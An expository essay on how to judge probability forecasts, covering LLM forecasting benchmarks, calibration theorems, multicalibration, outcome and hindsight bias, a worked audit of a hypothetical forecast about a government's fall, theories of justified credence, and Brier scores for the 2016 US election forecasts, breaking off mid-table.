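AI forecasters do much worse on Polymarket questions when they can't look anything up. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave 3,000 resolved questions to four versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen, none of them the newest when the paper appeared. On about 1,500 questions settled from the end of June 2025 onwards, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.216, so their discrimination exceeded their miscalibration by only 0.024 to 0.033.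 The smaller Qwen model scored 0.234, worse than the base rate. Li, Li and Cong intended these questions to postdate the Claude models' training data, but they list later training cutoffs for three of the four, one of them January 2026. Those models could have seen some of the answers, although the model with the earliest cutoff scored best.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 Kalshi questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227. The paper gives typical scores of 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters, the best performers in Tetlock's tournaments, and puts their expected calibration error at about 3 to 5 points, much better than the models'. But *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists a superforecaster score of 0.096 in 2024 on a different set of questions, ForecastBench. On that set, the general public scored 0.121, and the best AI model scored 0.122 with access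 to crowd forecasts and 0.136 without. Superforecasters' scores differ so much between the two papers that comparing an AI system's score on one set of questions with a human score on another reveals little about which is better.

*AI forecasting in 2026* draws on four quarterly contests between professional forecasters and AI systems on Metaculus, and finds the professionals still ahead. It also points to other research that favours Platt scaling, which corrects new forecasts using a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. In one study this improved the average Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. Platt scaling can correct a system that is consistently too confident or too cautious, but two events that the system gave the same probability will still have the same probability afterwards.

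## What a good record shows about a single forecast

Suppose A has given 30 percent to 100 earlier events, and 30 of them happened. Many people would take this record as support for the 30 percent that A gives to the government's fall, because events to which A gives 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time. Their reasoning assumes that the new question resembles the earlier ones in whatever made A succeed on them. If A did well by counting votes before confidence motions, the record is a good reason to trust A about another close vote. It is a much weaker reason if the government's survival depends on the prime minister's health.

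Bad records support the same kind of inference. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, in a 2011 survey also called *Calibration*, quote Tetlock's finding that between 1985 and 2005 pessimistic pundits gave bleak scenarios a 70 percent chance, but only 12 percent came true. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65 percent chance, and 15 percent came true. If one of the pessimists gave another country a 70 percent chance of breaking up, readers would do better to believe a much lower number, as long as the new question was like the old ones.

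### How a calibrated record can mislead

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell one case from another. Suppose 30 percent of minority governments fall within a year, and Hana says 30 percent for every one of them. Her record will show good calibration, but she would say 30 percent for a government even if half its cabinet had resigned that morning. Her number is reasonable for people who know only that the government is in a minority, but anyone who knows more has no reason to defer to her.

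In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), the weather alternates between wet and dry days, and a forecaster who says 50 percent every day is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Foster and Vohra's survey describes another forecaster, who says 90 percent before wet days and 10 percent before dry ones. This forecaster has a Brier score of only 0.01 but is miscalibrated, because it always rains after a forecast of 90 percent. Even so, a 90 percent forecast from the second forecaster is far more useful than the first forecaster's 50 percent for deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

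Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they did when political and weather markets were combined. Suppose 50 of A's 100 forecasts were about coalitions, 25 of which fell, and 50 were about single-party governments, 5 of which fell. In total, 30 of the 100 governments still fell, but A's 30 percent was 20 points too low for coalitions and 20 points too high for single-party governments. Each gap is about three standard errors, so neither is likely to be luck. If the present government is a coalition, A's record suggests a probability nearer 50 percent.

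A forecaster can even improve the calibration of a record by misstating a probability. Suppose A has given 30 percent to nine events and three of them happened, a frequency of 33 percent. A now believes a tenth event has only a 1 percent chance of happening. If A says 30 percent anyway and the event doesn't happen, the frequency becomes three in ten and the group is perfectly calibrated, although the last forecast was 29 points above what A believed. A proper scoring rule discourages this. When the event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.09 for saying 30 percent and 0.0001 for saying 1 percent.

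### Foster and Vohra's randomized forecaster

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be. Oakes had shown that no fixed rule can guarantee this, because the weather could depend on the forecasts in a way that makes the rule fail. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this problem by choosing partly at random. The weather may depend on all the earlier forecasts, but it can't depend on the outcome of the latest random choice.

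A little randomness is enough. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a method that randomizes only between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 10 percent. On the days with a 40 percent forecast, it has rained two more times than the forecasts implied, and on the days with a 50 percent forecast it has rained two fewer times. The forecaster tosses a coin to decide between 40 and 50:

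- If it rains, a forecast of 40 would increase the first error by 0.6, and a forecast of 50 would reduce the second by 0.5.
- If it stays dry, a forecast of 40 would reduce the first error by 0.4, and a forecast of 50 would increase the second by 0.5.

Either way, the toss is as likely to reduce an error as to increase one by a similar amount. The errors therefore grow much more slowly than the number of days, and the average error eventually shrinks to roughly the gap between neighbouring forecasts or less. If the two errors differ in size, the forecaster uses a weighted coin. The forecaster can always find either a forecast with no error or a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts. This is because 0 percent can never turn out too high and 100 percent can never turn out too low, so the errors must change direction somewhere between them.

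Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a more general argument, which he first made in 1995. He imagines a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather, possibly at random. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could announce the probability of rain each day. Having a good response to each strategy doesn't usually mean that one response works against all of them, just as every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of every child. Here, however, the minimax theorem, a standard result about finite games in which players may randomize, guarantees that a single forecasting strategy works against every rainmaker. According to Hart, many journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without sending it to reviewers because the result "cannot be true".

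The guarantee requires a long series of forecasts, with each outcome known before the next forecast. Hart shows that 1,000 days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 10 points, and a million to bring it down to 1 point. Few political forecasters answer that many questions, and they don't usually toss coins to choose their numbers, so such a method is an unlikely explanation for A's record. But the theorem shows that good calibration can't by itself prove that a forecaster knows anything about the events.

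### Sandroni's theorem about stricter tests

A stricter test might seem likely to catch the ignorant forecaster. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a very large class of tests can't. In his theorem, a test is any rule that takes a series of forecasts and outcomes and either passes or fails the forecaster. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

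- The test gives its verdict after a finite number of forecasts.
- Anyone who announces the true probabilities will pass with high probability, say 95 percent, whatever those probabilities are.
- The forecaster knows the test in advance and may randomize.

Under these assumptions, a forecaster who knows nothing about what produces the outcomes can use a method that has at least a 95 percent chance of passing the test, whatever the outcomes are.

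If a test of a single forecast failed everyone who said 30 percent when the event then happened, it would fail true experts 30 percent of the time, which is too often. It can safely fail only people who gave 5 percent or less to what happened, and anyone can avoid that by saying 50 percent. Longer tests can be more demanding, but Sandroni's proof uses the same kind of argument as Hart's. Forecasters who knew the true probabilities could pass by announcing them, so a minimax theorem provides a randomized method that passes whatever the true probabilities are.

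Shmaya extended the result to practically any test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, including tests that need not give a result in finite time. Keeping the test secret doesn't avoid the theorem, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones. Assuming something about the events in advance can help, but then the test no longer relies on the record alone. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers quickly, which computer scientists think is infeasible. So although a method for passing without knowledge always exists, it may be too difficult for anyone to use.

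Comparing forecasters is more promising. If one of them knows the true probabilities and the other doesn't, some tests can identify the one who knows. One such test is to check how often it rained on the days when the first forecaster said 30 percent and the second said 60, since they can't both be right about those days. However, if neither forecaster knows the true probabilities, both may still be able to pass.

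### Why nobody can verify the forecast for each case

A good average record doesn't show a patient whether their own forecast is right. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) studies forecasts that give a whole probability curve for a numerical quantity, such as a blood pressure or a vote share. It calls a forecaster *individually calibrated* if, in every single case, the outcome has a 10 percent probability of falling in the lowest tenth of the curve, a 50 percent probability of falling in the lower half, and so on. For a deterministic forecaster, who always gives the same forecast from the same information, this means having exactly the right curve for every case.

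Zhao and colleagues prove that no finite set of data can confirm this if no two cases are exactly alike. If a checking procedure sometimes approves a deterministic forecaster, there is another possible set of true probabilities for which the forecaster is badly wrong about practically every case, but the procedure approves it at least as often. As with the secretly fixed days, this is possible because each case has only one outcome.

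The proof no longer applies if we assume that similar cases have similar probabilities. Trusting A's record relies on nearly the same unstated assumption, and Zhao and colleagues warn that such assumptions are usually hard to verify. They propose that the forecaster randomize, which makes individual calibration possible but changes its meaning. It now means that the forecast, which varies randomly, falls above or below the outcome as often as it should. Averaging several forecasts for the same patient destroys this property, so the method doesn't give the patient one trustworthy number.

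Zhao and Ermon suggest in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2021) that forecasters offer insurance instead. Suppose a patient will gain $10 from a product if it works and lose $2 if it doesn't, and the forecaster says it has a 50 percent chance of working. If that forecast is right, the patient's expected gain is $4. The patient can agree, at the forecaster's odds, to pay the forecaster $6 if the product works and receive $6 if it doesn't, and will then gain $4 either way. The forecaster may lose money on this patient, but only has to break even over many. The insurance makes it safe for the patient to act on the forecast, but doesn't show that the forecast was right.

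### Calibration on many subgroups

Nobody can check the probability for a single case, but one can check groups much narrower than "everything to which A gave 30 percent". *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated on many groups, which are chosen in advance and may overlap. For A, the groups might include coalitions, governments that have lost a budget vote, and governments in their first year. A's opposite errors on coalitions and single-party governments would then be obvious. According to Roth and colleagues, the amount of data needed grows only modestly with the number of groups.

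Whether a forecaster looks calibrated still depends on how the days are grouped. Foster and Vohra's survey gives an example in which two dry days always follow two wet ones, and two wet days always follow two dry ones. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day is calibrated overall, and also on odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately. But checking just the days that come after two dry ones reveals the failure, because all of those days are wet.

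The strictest version requires calibration on every group that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. Even this doesn't determine the probability for any single case, because Dawid's uniqueness result holds only in the long run. A randomized forecaster could also eventually pass any list of such checks. In practice, though, each group on which A is calibrated rules out one way the present government might differ from the record. If A is calibrated on coalitions, for example, the fact that this government is a coalition is no longer a reason to distrust the 30 percent.

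### How two forecasters can refute each other

Roth and colleagues use disagreements between forecasters to find groups worth checking. Suppose A and C have both given probabilities for the same 1,000 governments. They count any gap of more than 5 points as a disagreement, and they want to disagree about fewer than 5 percent of the cases. At first they disagree about 400:

| Group | Governments | A's forecast | C's forecast | Share that fell |
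|---|---|---|---|---|
| C gave the higher number | 300 | 30 percent | 60 percent | 50 percent |
| A gave the higher number | 100 | 50 percent | 30 percent | 35 percent |

In the group of 300, A's and C's forecasts are 30 points apart, so the share of those governments that fell had to be at least 15 points away from one forecast or the other. With 300 independent cases, luck can easily explain a gap of about 6 points but not one of 15, so the data were bound to refute at least one of the forecasts.

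To decide who should make the first correction, the procedure multiplies each group's share of all the cases by the square of each forecaster's error in that group. For the group of 300, this gives 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.012 for A and 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003 for C. Both figures for the group of 100 are smaller. A therefore goes first and raises all 300 forecasts by 20 points, to 50 percent. This lowers A's average Brier score over the 1,000 governments by exactly 0.012.

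In the second round, C lowers the forecasts for the same 300 governments from 60 percent to 50. In the third, A lowers the forecasts for the other 100 from 50 percent to 35. A and C are then never more than 5 points apart, and the process ends. In general, each correction lowers one forecaster's Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't fall below 0, so the corrections must eventually stop. Two forecasters who accept the same data therefore can't keep disagreeing about a large share of the cases.

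The corrections are useful for new governments only if the old and new ones are random draws from the same population, and if there are enough cases to rule out luck. The cases should also be fresh, meaning that neither forecaster used them to develop their forecasts. Roth and colleagues show that the number required is on the order of

1/(α³ε²)

where ε is the gap that counts as a disagreement and α is roughly the share of cases on which disagreement may remain. If both are 0.1, this comes to 100,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. That is what it takes to guarantee agreement between any two forecasters, and a pair with a few large, simple disagreements might need far fewer cases. But A and C couldn't even begin with only one government.

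The procedure also guarantees only that the forecasters will agree, not that the probabilities they agree on are true. A and C now both give 300 governments a 50 percent chance of falling, but as with the secretly fixed days, half of those governments may have been certain to fall and the other half certain to survive. Still, each correction makes the forecasts more accurate on average.

The remaining disagreements may include the case someone cares about. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, one of the 1 percent of people about whom two forecasting models still disagree after the corrections. They admit they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. But because such people are rare, it is practical for an institution to refer them to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favourable to them.

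### Which record to use

A forecaster usually has several records, and they may support different conclusions. Suppose A has given 30 percent to 200 political events:

| Record | Forecasts of 30 percent | Events that happened | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All political questions | 200 | 60, or 30 percent | 6 points |
| Questions about governments | 40 | 18, or 45 percent | 14 points |
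| Governments of this country | 4 | 0 | 45 points |

A's supporters could cite the 200 forecasts as evidence that 30 percent is about right, and a critic could cite the 40 as evidence that it is too low. The last four seem the most relevant, but they show very little, because if 30 percent was right for each, there was a 24 percent chance that none of the four governments would fall. Choosing among these groups of forecasts is a case of the reference class problem, the subject of a 2007 paper by Hájek. We have to decide which of A's other forecasts are comparable to this one, as well as which governments are comparable to this one's.

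One compromise is to combine the wide record with the narrow one. If the wide record counts as 40 extra forecasts with a frequency of 30 percent, the combined estimate is (12 + 18)/80, or 37.5 percent. The choice of 40 depends on how much A's skill varies between subjects. A's four forecasts about this country can't show that, but records on many subjects or from many forecasters can help to estimate it.

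Dawid describes a similar trade-off for people assessing whether a prisoner is likely to commit a violent act if released. If they use everything they know about the prisoner, their probability might be more informative, but it is harder to show that such judgments are reliable. Using only a few standard characteristics discards information but makes the forecasts easier to test against outcomes. He suggests that in court this loss of information might be worth accepting, and that a law could specify which characteristics to use. If a forecaster's probabilities have passed suitable tests, he thinks other people can have "some limited confidence" in the next one.

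Choosing the record before looking at the results prevents A's supporters and critics from each picking the one that suits them. Which record they should choose still depends on why A succeeded, including what evidence A had and how far ahead A was forecasting, and on whether A still uses the same method. If A based the earlier forecasts on polls and this one on a conversation with a minister, even the 40 forecasts about governments may be a poor guide.

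## Judging a forecast by the reasoning behind it

Critics can also directly judge A's reasons for saying 30 percent. Most do so only after the government has fallen. By then, A's reasons for expecting it to survive look weaker than they did when A made the forecast, even to people who think the outcome shouldn't matter.

### How outcomes colour judgments of reasoning

*Outcome bias* means judging the quality of a decision or forecast by how things turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988) reported five experiments on it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students rated the thinking behind the decision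 on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Afterwards, the experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said they shouldn't, but those seven had shown the bias too.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description said, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200 instead, they rated his choice 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, although he got $200 either way.

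The fifth experiment included a case in which the better-reasoned choice had the worse result. Students imagined a classmate choosing between an ordinary deck of cards and a deck with an unknown share of red cards, where a red card would win each of them $20. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card is a reason to leave the unknown deck and a red card is a reason to stay with it. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them, and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

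These were small samples of students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Unlike the original students, most of them thought outcomes should count. The 44 who disagreed still gave higher ratings after a success, 1.71 compared with 0.96 after a death.

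Those who thought outcomes should count had a point, because in ordinary life a bad outcome can be evidence of bad reasoning. Baron and Hershey accept this when the person judging a decision doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. If the government falls, someone who has seen only A's number may reasonably suspect that A overlooked something, but someone who has read all of A's reasons can infer much less from the fall. When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey recommend going through the reasoning again from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time.

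### An audit of A's 30 percent

Suppose A published the forecast on 1 July with a page of reasons, and an auditor read it that week.

The auditor starts with the definition. A wrote that the government would "fall by 31 December", which leaves it unclear whether it would count as a fall if the prime minister resigned and a colleague took over with the same cabinet. A says it wouldn't, and gives that outcome a 5 percent chance. For readers who would count it, adding those 5 points brings A's forecast to 35 percent.

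An auditor next considers the evidence available in July. A wrote that the government is four seats short of a majority and depends on a small party. In June that party's leader threatened to vote against the October budget unless ministers dropped a fuel tax. The auditor could ask whether the number suits what the forecaster knew, and what the forecaster would have known after a reasonable search. A commenter on *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a blog post about lucky predictions, separates these two questions. If the party leader had withdrawn his threat on the radio on 28 June and A missed it, 30 percent might suit what A knew, but A should have looked harder. A secret memo that journalists uncover in September does not count against A on either question.

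A's base rate is that 30 percent of minority governments fall within a year, but the forecast covers only six months. If the risk is constant, the chance of surviving six months is √0.70, or 83.7 percent, so the six-month base rate is 16.3 percent. The auditor also asks why A didn't use only governments that faced a disputed budget. A answers that there have been only nine, too few to give a reliable rate.

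A then adjusts the base rate for the threat. In A's records, an ally had made a similar threat before 55 percent of the falls, but in only 25 percent of the half-years that governments survived. The likelihood ratio is 55/25, or 2.2. The base rate corresponds to odds of 0.163/0.837, or 0.195, and

0.195 × 2.2 = 0.429

which is a probability of 30 percent. Had A also raised the number because the government lacked a majority, the auditor should have objected, since every minority government lacks one and the base rate already reflects that.

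The number should also fit A's other forecasts. A has given a 40 percent chance that parliament will reject the budget, a 60 percent chance that the government will fall if it does, and a 10 percent chance that it will fall if the budget passes. Together these imply

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the party leader's threat influenced both calculations.

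The auditor then changes one assumption at a time:

| Changed assumption | A's forecast becomes |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for the threat is 1.5, not 2.2 | 23 percent |
| Likelihood ratio for the threat is 4, not 2.2 | 44 percent |
| Chance of a rejected budget is 50 percent, not 40 | 35 percent |
| Chance of a fall after rejection is 90 percent, not 60 | 42 percent |
| Chance of a fall after the budget passes is 3 percent, not 10 | 26 percent |

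This shows that 30 percent is a rough figure and helps explain why A disagrees with B and C. A would say 60 percent, like C, if parliament were certain to reject the budget, so A and C may disagree mainly about the vote. But A would say 10 percent even if the budget were certain to pass, so B, who says 2 percent, must think governments fall for other reasons less often than A thinks they do.

Finally, the auditor asks what would change A's mind. A has already said that the forecast would move to 60 percent if parliament rejects the budget and 10 percent if the budget passes. Suppose A had instead said that it would rise to 60 percent after a rejection and stay at 30 percent otherwise. Then 30 percent would already be too low, because the forecast could rise but not fall. With a 40 percent chance of rejection, it should be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30, or 42 percent.

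### Coherence checks

The last three steps all depend on how A's numbers fit together. An auditor can check this without knowing any outcomes, which is especially useful for questions that won't have an answer for years. Some common checks are:

- *Complements.* If A says 30 percent for a fall and, when someone asks separately, 75 for survival, the total is 105 instead of 100. A would then be willing to pay $1.05 for two bets that will return exactly $1 between them.
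- *Nested dates.* A government that falls by September has also fallen by December. If A gives 35 percent to a fall by September and 30 percent to a fall by December, at least one number is wrong.
- *Conditional probabilities.* A gives a rejected budget 40 percent and a fall after rejection 60 percent, so A must give 24 percent to both happening. If A separately says 15 percent, at least one of the three numbers has to change.

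A failed check doesn't show which number to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says that a candidate has a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5. The smallest correction that makes the numbers consistent moves both to 45 percent. By the accuracy-dominance argument, this must improve the total Brier score for the two questions, whatever happens. But it can make one of the forecasts worse. If the true probabilities were 40 and 30 percent, the first forecast was right before the correction and 5 points too high after it.

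Researchers have used these checks on language models, which can answer thousands of related questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, gave ten kinds of check to forecasters built from eight models of the time. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's numbers. Then they tested whether the less consistent forecasters also had worse Brier scores on questions with known answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency and Brier scores rose together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship:

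| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditional probabilities | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Complements | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| At least one of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some checks predicted accuracy well and others hardly at all. The complement check may have done poorly because a forecaster can always pass it by answering 50 percent to every question. Part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions. The table compares each forecaster's overall results, so it gives a reason to trust a consistent forecaster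 more, but it doesn't show that any particular consistent forecast is accurate.

Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers until nobody could guarantee a profit by betting against them. This made the answers more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

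Evidence conflicts on whether newer models still have this problem. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. But when Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with access to web search, related questions separately, its probabilities for an event and its complement typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100 percent. Asking the questions together might give different results. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) treat these as different tests. Separate conversations test whether all of a model's answers fit one set of probabilities, while a single conversation tests only whether the model can keep its numbers consistent when it sees them together. The paper also found that models generally broke Bayes's rule when they revised probabilities, but did much better when they could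 reason at length and run code.

### Whether good reasoning goes with accuracy

Yuan and colleagues suspected that fixing inconsistent forecasts required looking at the reasons for them. For each question, they had GPT-5.1 forecast a group of related events and explain each forecast. They then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts using both the numbers and the explanations. On 1,587 new questions, this improved the average Brier score by 9.3 percent. When they left out the explanations, the improvement was only 2.7 percent, about the same as from changing the numbers just enough to make them consistent. A model without this training removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4 percent worse.

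The explanations therefore contained useful information that wasn't in the numbers. This doesn't show that the explanations were good, since a weak argument can mention a useful fact. It also doesn't show that GPT-5.1 based its numbers on them, because a model, like a person, can give a plausible explanation that played little part in its forecast.

Research on human forecasters compares explanations more directly. *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2022) used software to analyse explanations from several forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters referred more often to comparison classes, as A did with minority governments. They also wrote more about the past and did more to weigh conflicting considerations. Training and teamwork made forecasters more accurate and made their explanations more like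 those of the best forecasters. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) found that people's language alone could predict their forecasting skill, for both geopolitics and company earnings.

These studies support asking some of the audit's questions, especially the one about base rates. They are weaker evidence about any single forecast, because they mostly show what skilled forecasters tend to write. A poor forecaster who started mentioning a comparison class in every explanation wouldn't necessarily become more accurate.

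Organisations can require forecasters to justify how they reached their numbers (*process accountability*) or to answer for their scores (*outcome accountability*). Earlier laboratory research had suggested that outcome accountability leads to worse judgment. Chang and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* by randomly assigning more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning, and their lead grew over time. However, process accountability led forecasters to share more useful knowledge, and combining the two kept some of the benefits of each.

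When results arrive regularly, replacing scores with audits of the reasoning would be a mistake, because forecasters can learn from scores that an approach works even if it isn't in anyone's guidelines. They can't learn this from an event that happens once or whose outcome is decades away, so they have to rely more on the reasoning.

### What makes a credence justified

Judging the reasoning behind a forecast requires a standard for good reasoning. Philosophers often call a credence *justified* if the person ought to have it, or at least may have it, whether or not it turns out to be accurate. *Evidentialists* hold that a credence is justified if it fits the person's evidence, whereas *reliabilists* hold that it is justified if a reliable process produced it. Konek mentions both as good properties of a credence, and gives wishful thinking as an example of an unreliable process because it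 tends to produce inaccurate credences.

A process that produces full beliefs is reliable if most of the beliefs are true, but a credence of 30 percent isn't true or false, so reliability needs a different definition for credences. Jeff Dunn, in *Reliability for degrees of belief* (2015), takes up Ramsey's idea and counts a process as reliable if the credences it produces are well calibrated. Weng Hong Tang, in *Reliability theories of justified credence* (2016), instead judges a credence by its grounds. On his account, A's credence of 30 percent is justified if the objective probability of a fall, given that someone has A's grounds, is about 30 percent.

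Pettigrew argues in *What is justified credence?* that these two accounts, correctly understood, count the same credences as justified. He objects that neither explains why justification is worth having. His own account also counts those credences as justified, but it connects justification to accuracy.

Evidentialists and reliabilists usually agree, because following the evidence is usually a reliable process. They disagree when the evidence is misleading. Suppose a warehouse holds thousands of bags of 100 balls, each with a label stating how many are red. The clerk who writes the labels has always been honest, but a fault in the counting machine now doubles every number, and nobody knows. Two people look at a bag labelled 60 that really contains 30 red balls:

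- A trusts the label and has a credence of 60 percent in drawing red.
- Ines, who believes that halving numbers brings good luck, halves the 60 and has a credence of 30 percent.

Evidentialists approve of A and criticise Ines, since both have excellent evidence for 60 percent and only A follows it. Reliabilists who look at how the two processes perform in this warehouse must approve of Ines and criticise A, because Ines's process is perfectly calibrated, while the ball is red only 30 percent of the time when A's process produces a credence of 60 percent.

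Many people will find it hard to blame A or praise Ines. A reliabilist could reply that A's real process is "trusting honest clerks", which is reliable in general, and that Ines's is "halving numbers for luck", which usually isn't. But then reliabilists have to say how broadly to describe a process, a problem much like deciding which of A's past forecasts are comparable to this one.

An auditor needs A's page of reasons to check whether the 30 percent fits the evidence. To check whether A's process is reliable, the auditor needs the results of many other forecasts that A or others made in the same way, and the page of reasons helps here too by showing what "the same way" means. If the record is good but the argument is poor, as with Ines, users of the forecast may sensibly rely on the number while the process keeps working, but they have little idea when it will stop. Ines's credences, for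 example, will become badly calibrated once someone repairs the machine.

### Whether an audit is only a matter of taste

A sceptic could object that an audit is closer to an opinion than a measurement, because no outcome can show whether it is right. One auditor may like A's comparison with minority governments while another would prefer a comparison with governments facing disputed budgets, and whatever happens in July won't show which comparison is better.

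The objection doesn't apply to every step. Using the annual base rate for a six-month period would have been an error whatever the auditor's preferences. So would giving a fall 30 percent and survival 75 percent, since the two add up to more than 100 percent. For the steps that do call for judgment, the auditor can work out how much the disagreement changes the forecast. If using the base rate for governments facing disputed budgets would have led to a forecast of 33 percent, the two auditors have little to argue about.

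We can also test whether auditors' preferences are related to accuracy. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 unrelated questions, and an auditor reads their reasons and picks the better-argued forecast for each question before anyone knows the answer. If the choices were only a matter of taste, the auditor's picks should get the better Brier score about half the time. If they did so on 65 questions, luck would be a poor explanation, because chance alone would produce a result at least that good less than once in 500 tests. The sceptic is right that audits ultimately need outcomes, but these can come from other forecasts. An auditor who has passed the test therefore has some authority to criticise A's reasoning in July.

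Hindsight is a more serious problem for an auditor who starts work in December. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff told people how a situation had turned out and asked what probability people who didn't know the outcome would have assigned to it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities such people actually assigned. An auditor who knows that the government fell is likely to think the evidence for a fall was stronger than it seemed in July. Trying to be fair may not be enough to prevent this, since Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that asking people to explain how the opposite result could have happened reduced hindsight bias but didn't remove it.

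The best protection is to write and date the audit before the outcome is known. The auditor should record which steps look weak and what number would have been better. Suppose the auditor wrote in July that A had underestimated the risk of the government falling for reasons other than the budget, and that the probability of a fall if the budget passed should be 20 percent instead of 10. That change would have raised A's overall forecast from 30 to 36 percent. In October parliament passes the budget, and in November a bribery scandal brings the government down. The fall favours the auditor's 20 percent over A's 10 by two to one. This is modest evidence for a criticism the auditor made before anyone knew about the scandal. If the auditor had first made it in December, it would have been hard to tell whether it identified a real weakness in A's reasoning or only reflected the news.

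Writing down the steps also makes it easier to recognise a lucky forecast. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* gives the example of a fencer who predicts victory, loses fourteen touches in a row, and wins only because the opponent is disqualified for brutality. It recommends splitting the prediction into parts, such as who will win the bout and who will score more touches. Suppose C said 60 percent mainly because parliament seemed almost sure to reject the budget. After the fall, C's forecast has a better Brier score than A's. But if C had also published a forecast for the budget vote, everyone would have seen in October that the main reason for the 60 percent had failed.

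If nobody audited the forecast before the outcome was known, an organisation can still give A's page of reasons to auditors who haven't heard what happened. That might work for a forecast about a minor government in a distant country, but it would be hard to find auditors who don't know who won the last American presidential election.

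## Whether the 2016 election forecasts were wrong

Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton in the 2016 American presidential election. Forecasters published their numbers before the vote, and several explained their methods, so critics who now know the result can still check what each one claimed and why. A candidate needs at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes to become president, and almost every state gives all its votes to whoever comes first there. Clinton won the national popular vote by 2.1 percentage points, but Trump won the presidency after narrowly carrying Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin.

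### The final numbers and their scores

Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28.6 percent chance in its last update, according to The Independent's *Final forecast from Nate Silver's 538 ups Clinton's chances of victory*. The New York Times (2016) gave him 15 percent, and compared Clinton's chance of losing to the chance that a professional kicker misses a 37-yard field goal. HuffPost simulated the election 10 million times, and Clinton reached 270 electoral votes in 9.8 million of them, which left Trump about a 2 percent chance.

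The Princeton Election Consortium, neuroscientist Sam Wang's site, is harder to score because it published two numbers. It had given Clinton a 98 to 99 percent chance of winning for some time, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016) reported over 99 percent on the day of the vote. But that same morning, Wang (2016) gave her 93 percent in *Final Projections 2016*, after allowing for a larger polling error.

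| Forecast | Trump's chance | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Likelihood ratio in FiveThirtyEight's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 28.6 percent | 0.51 | 1.25 | |
| New York Times | 15 percent | 0.72 | 1.90 | 1.9 to 1 |
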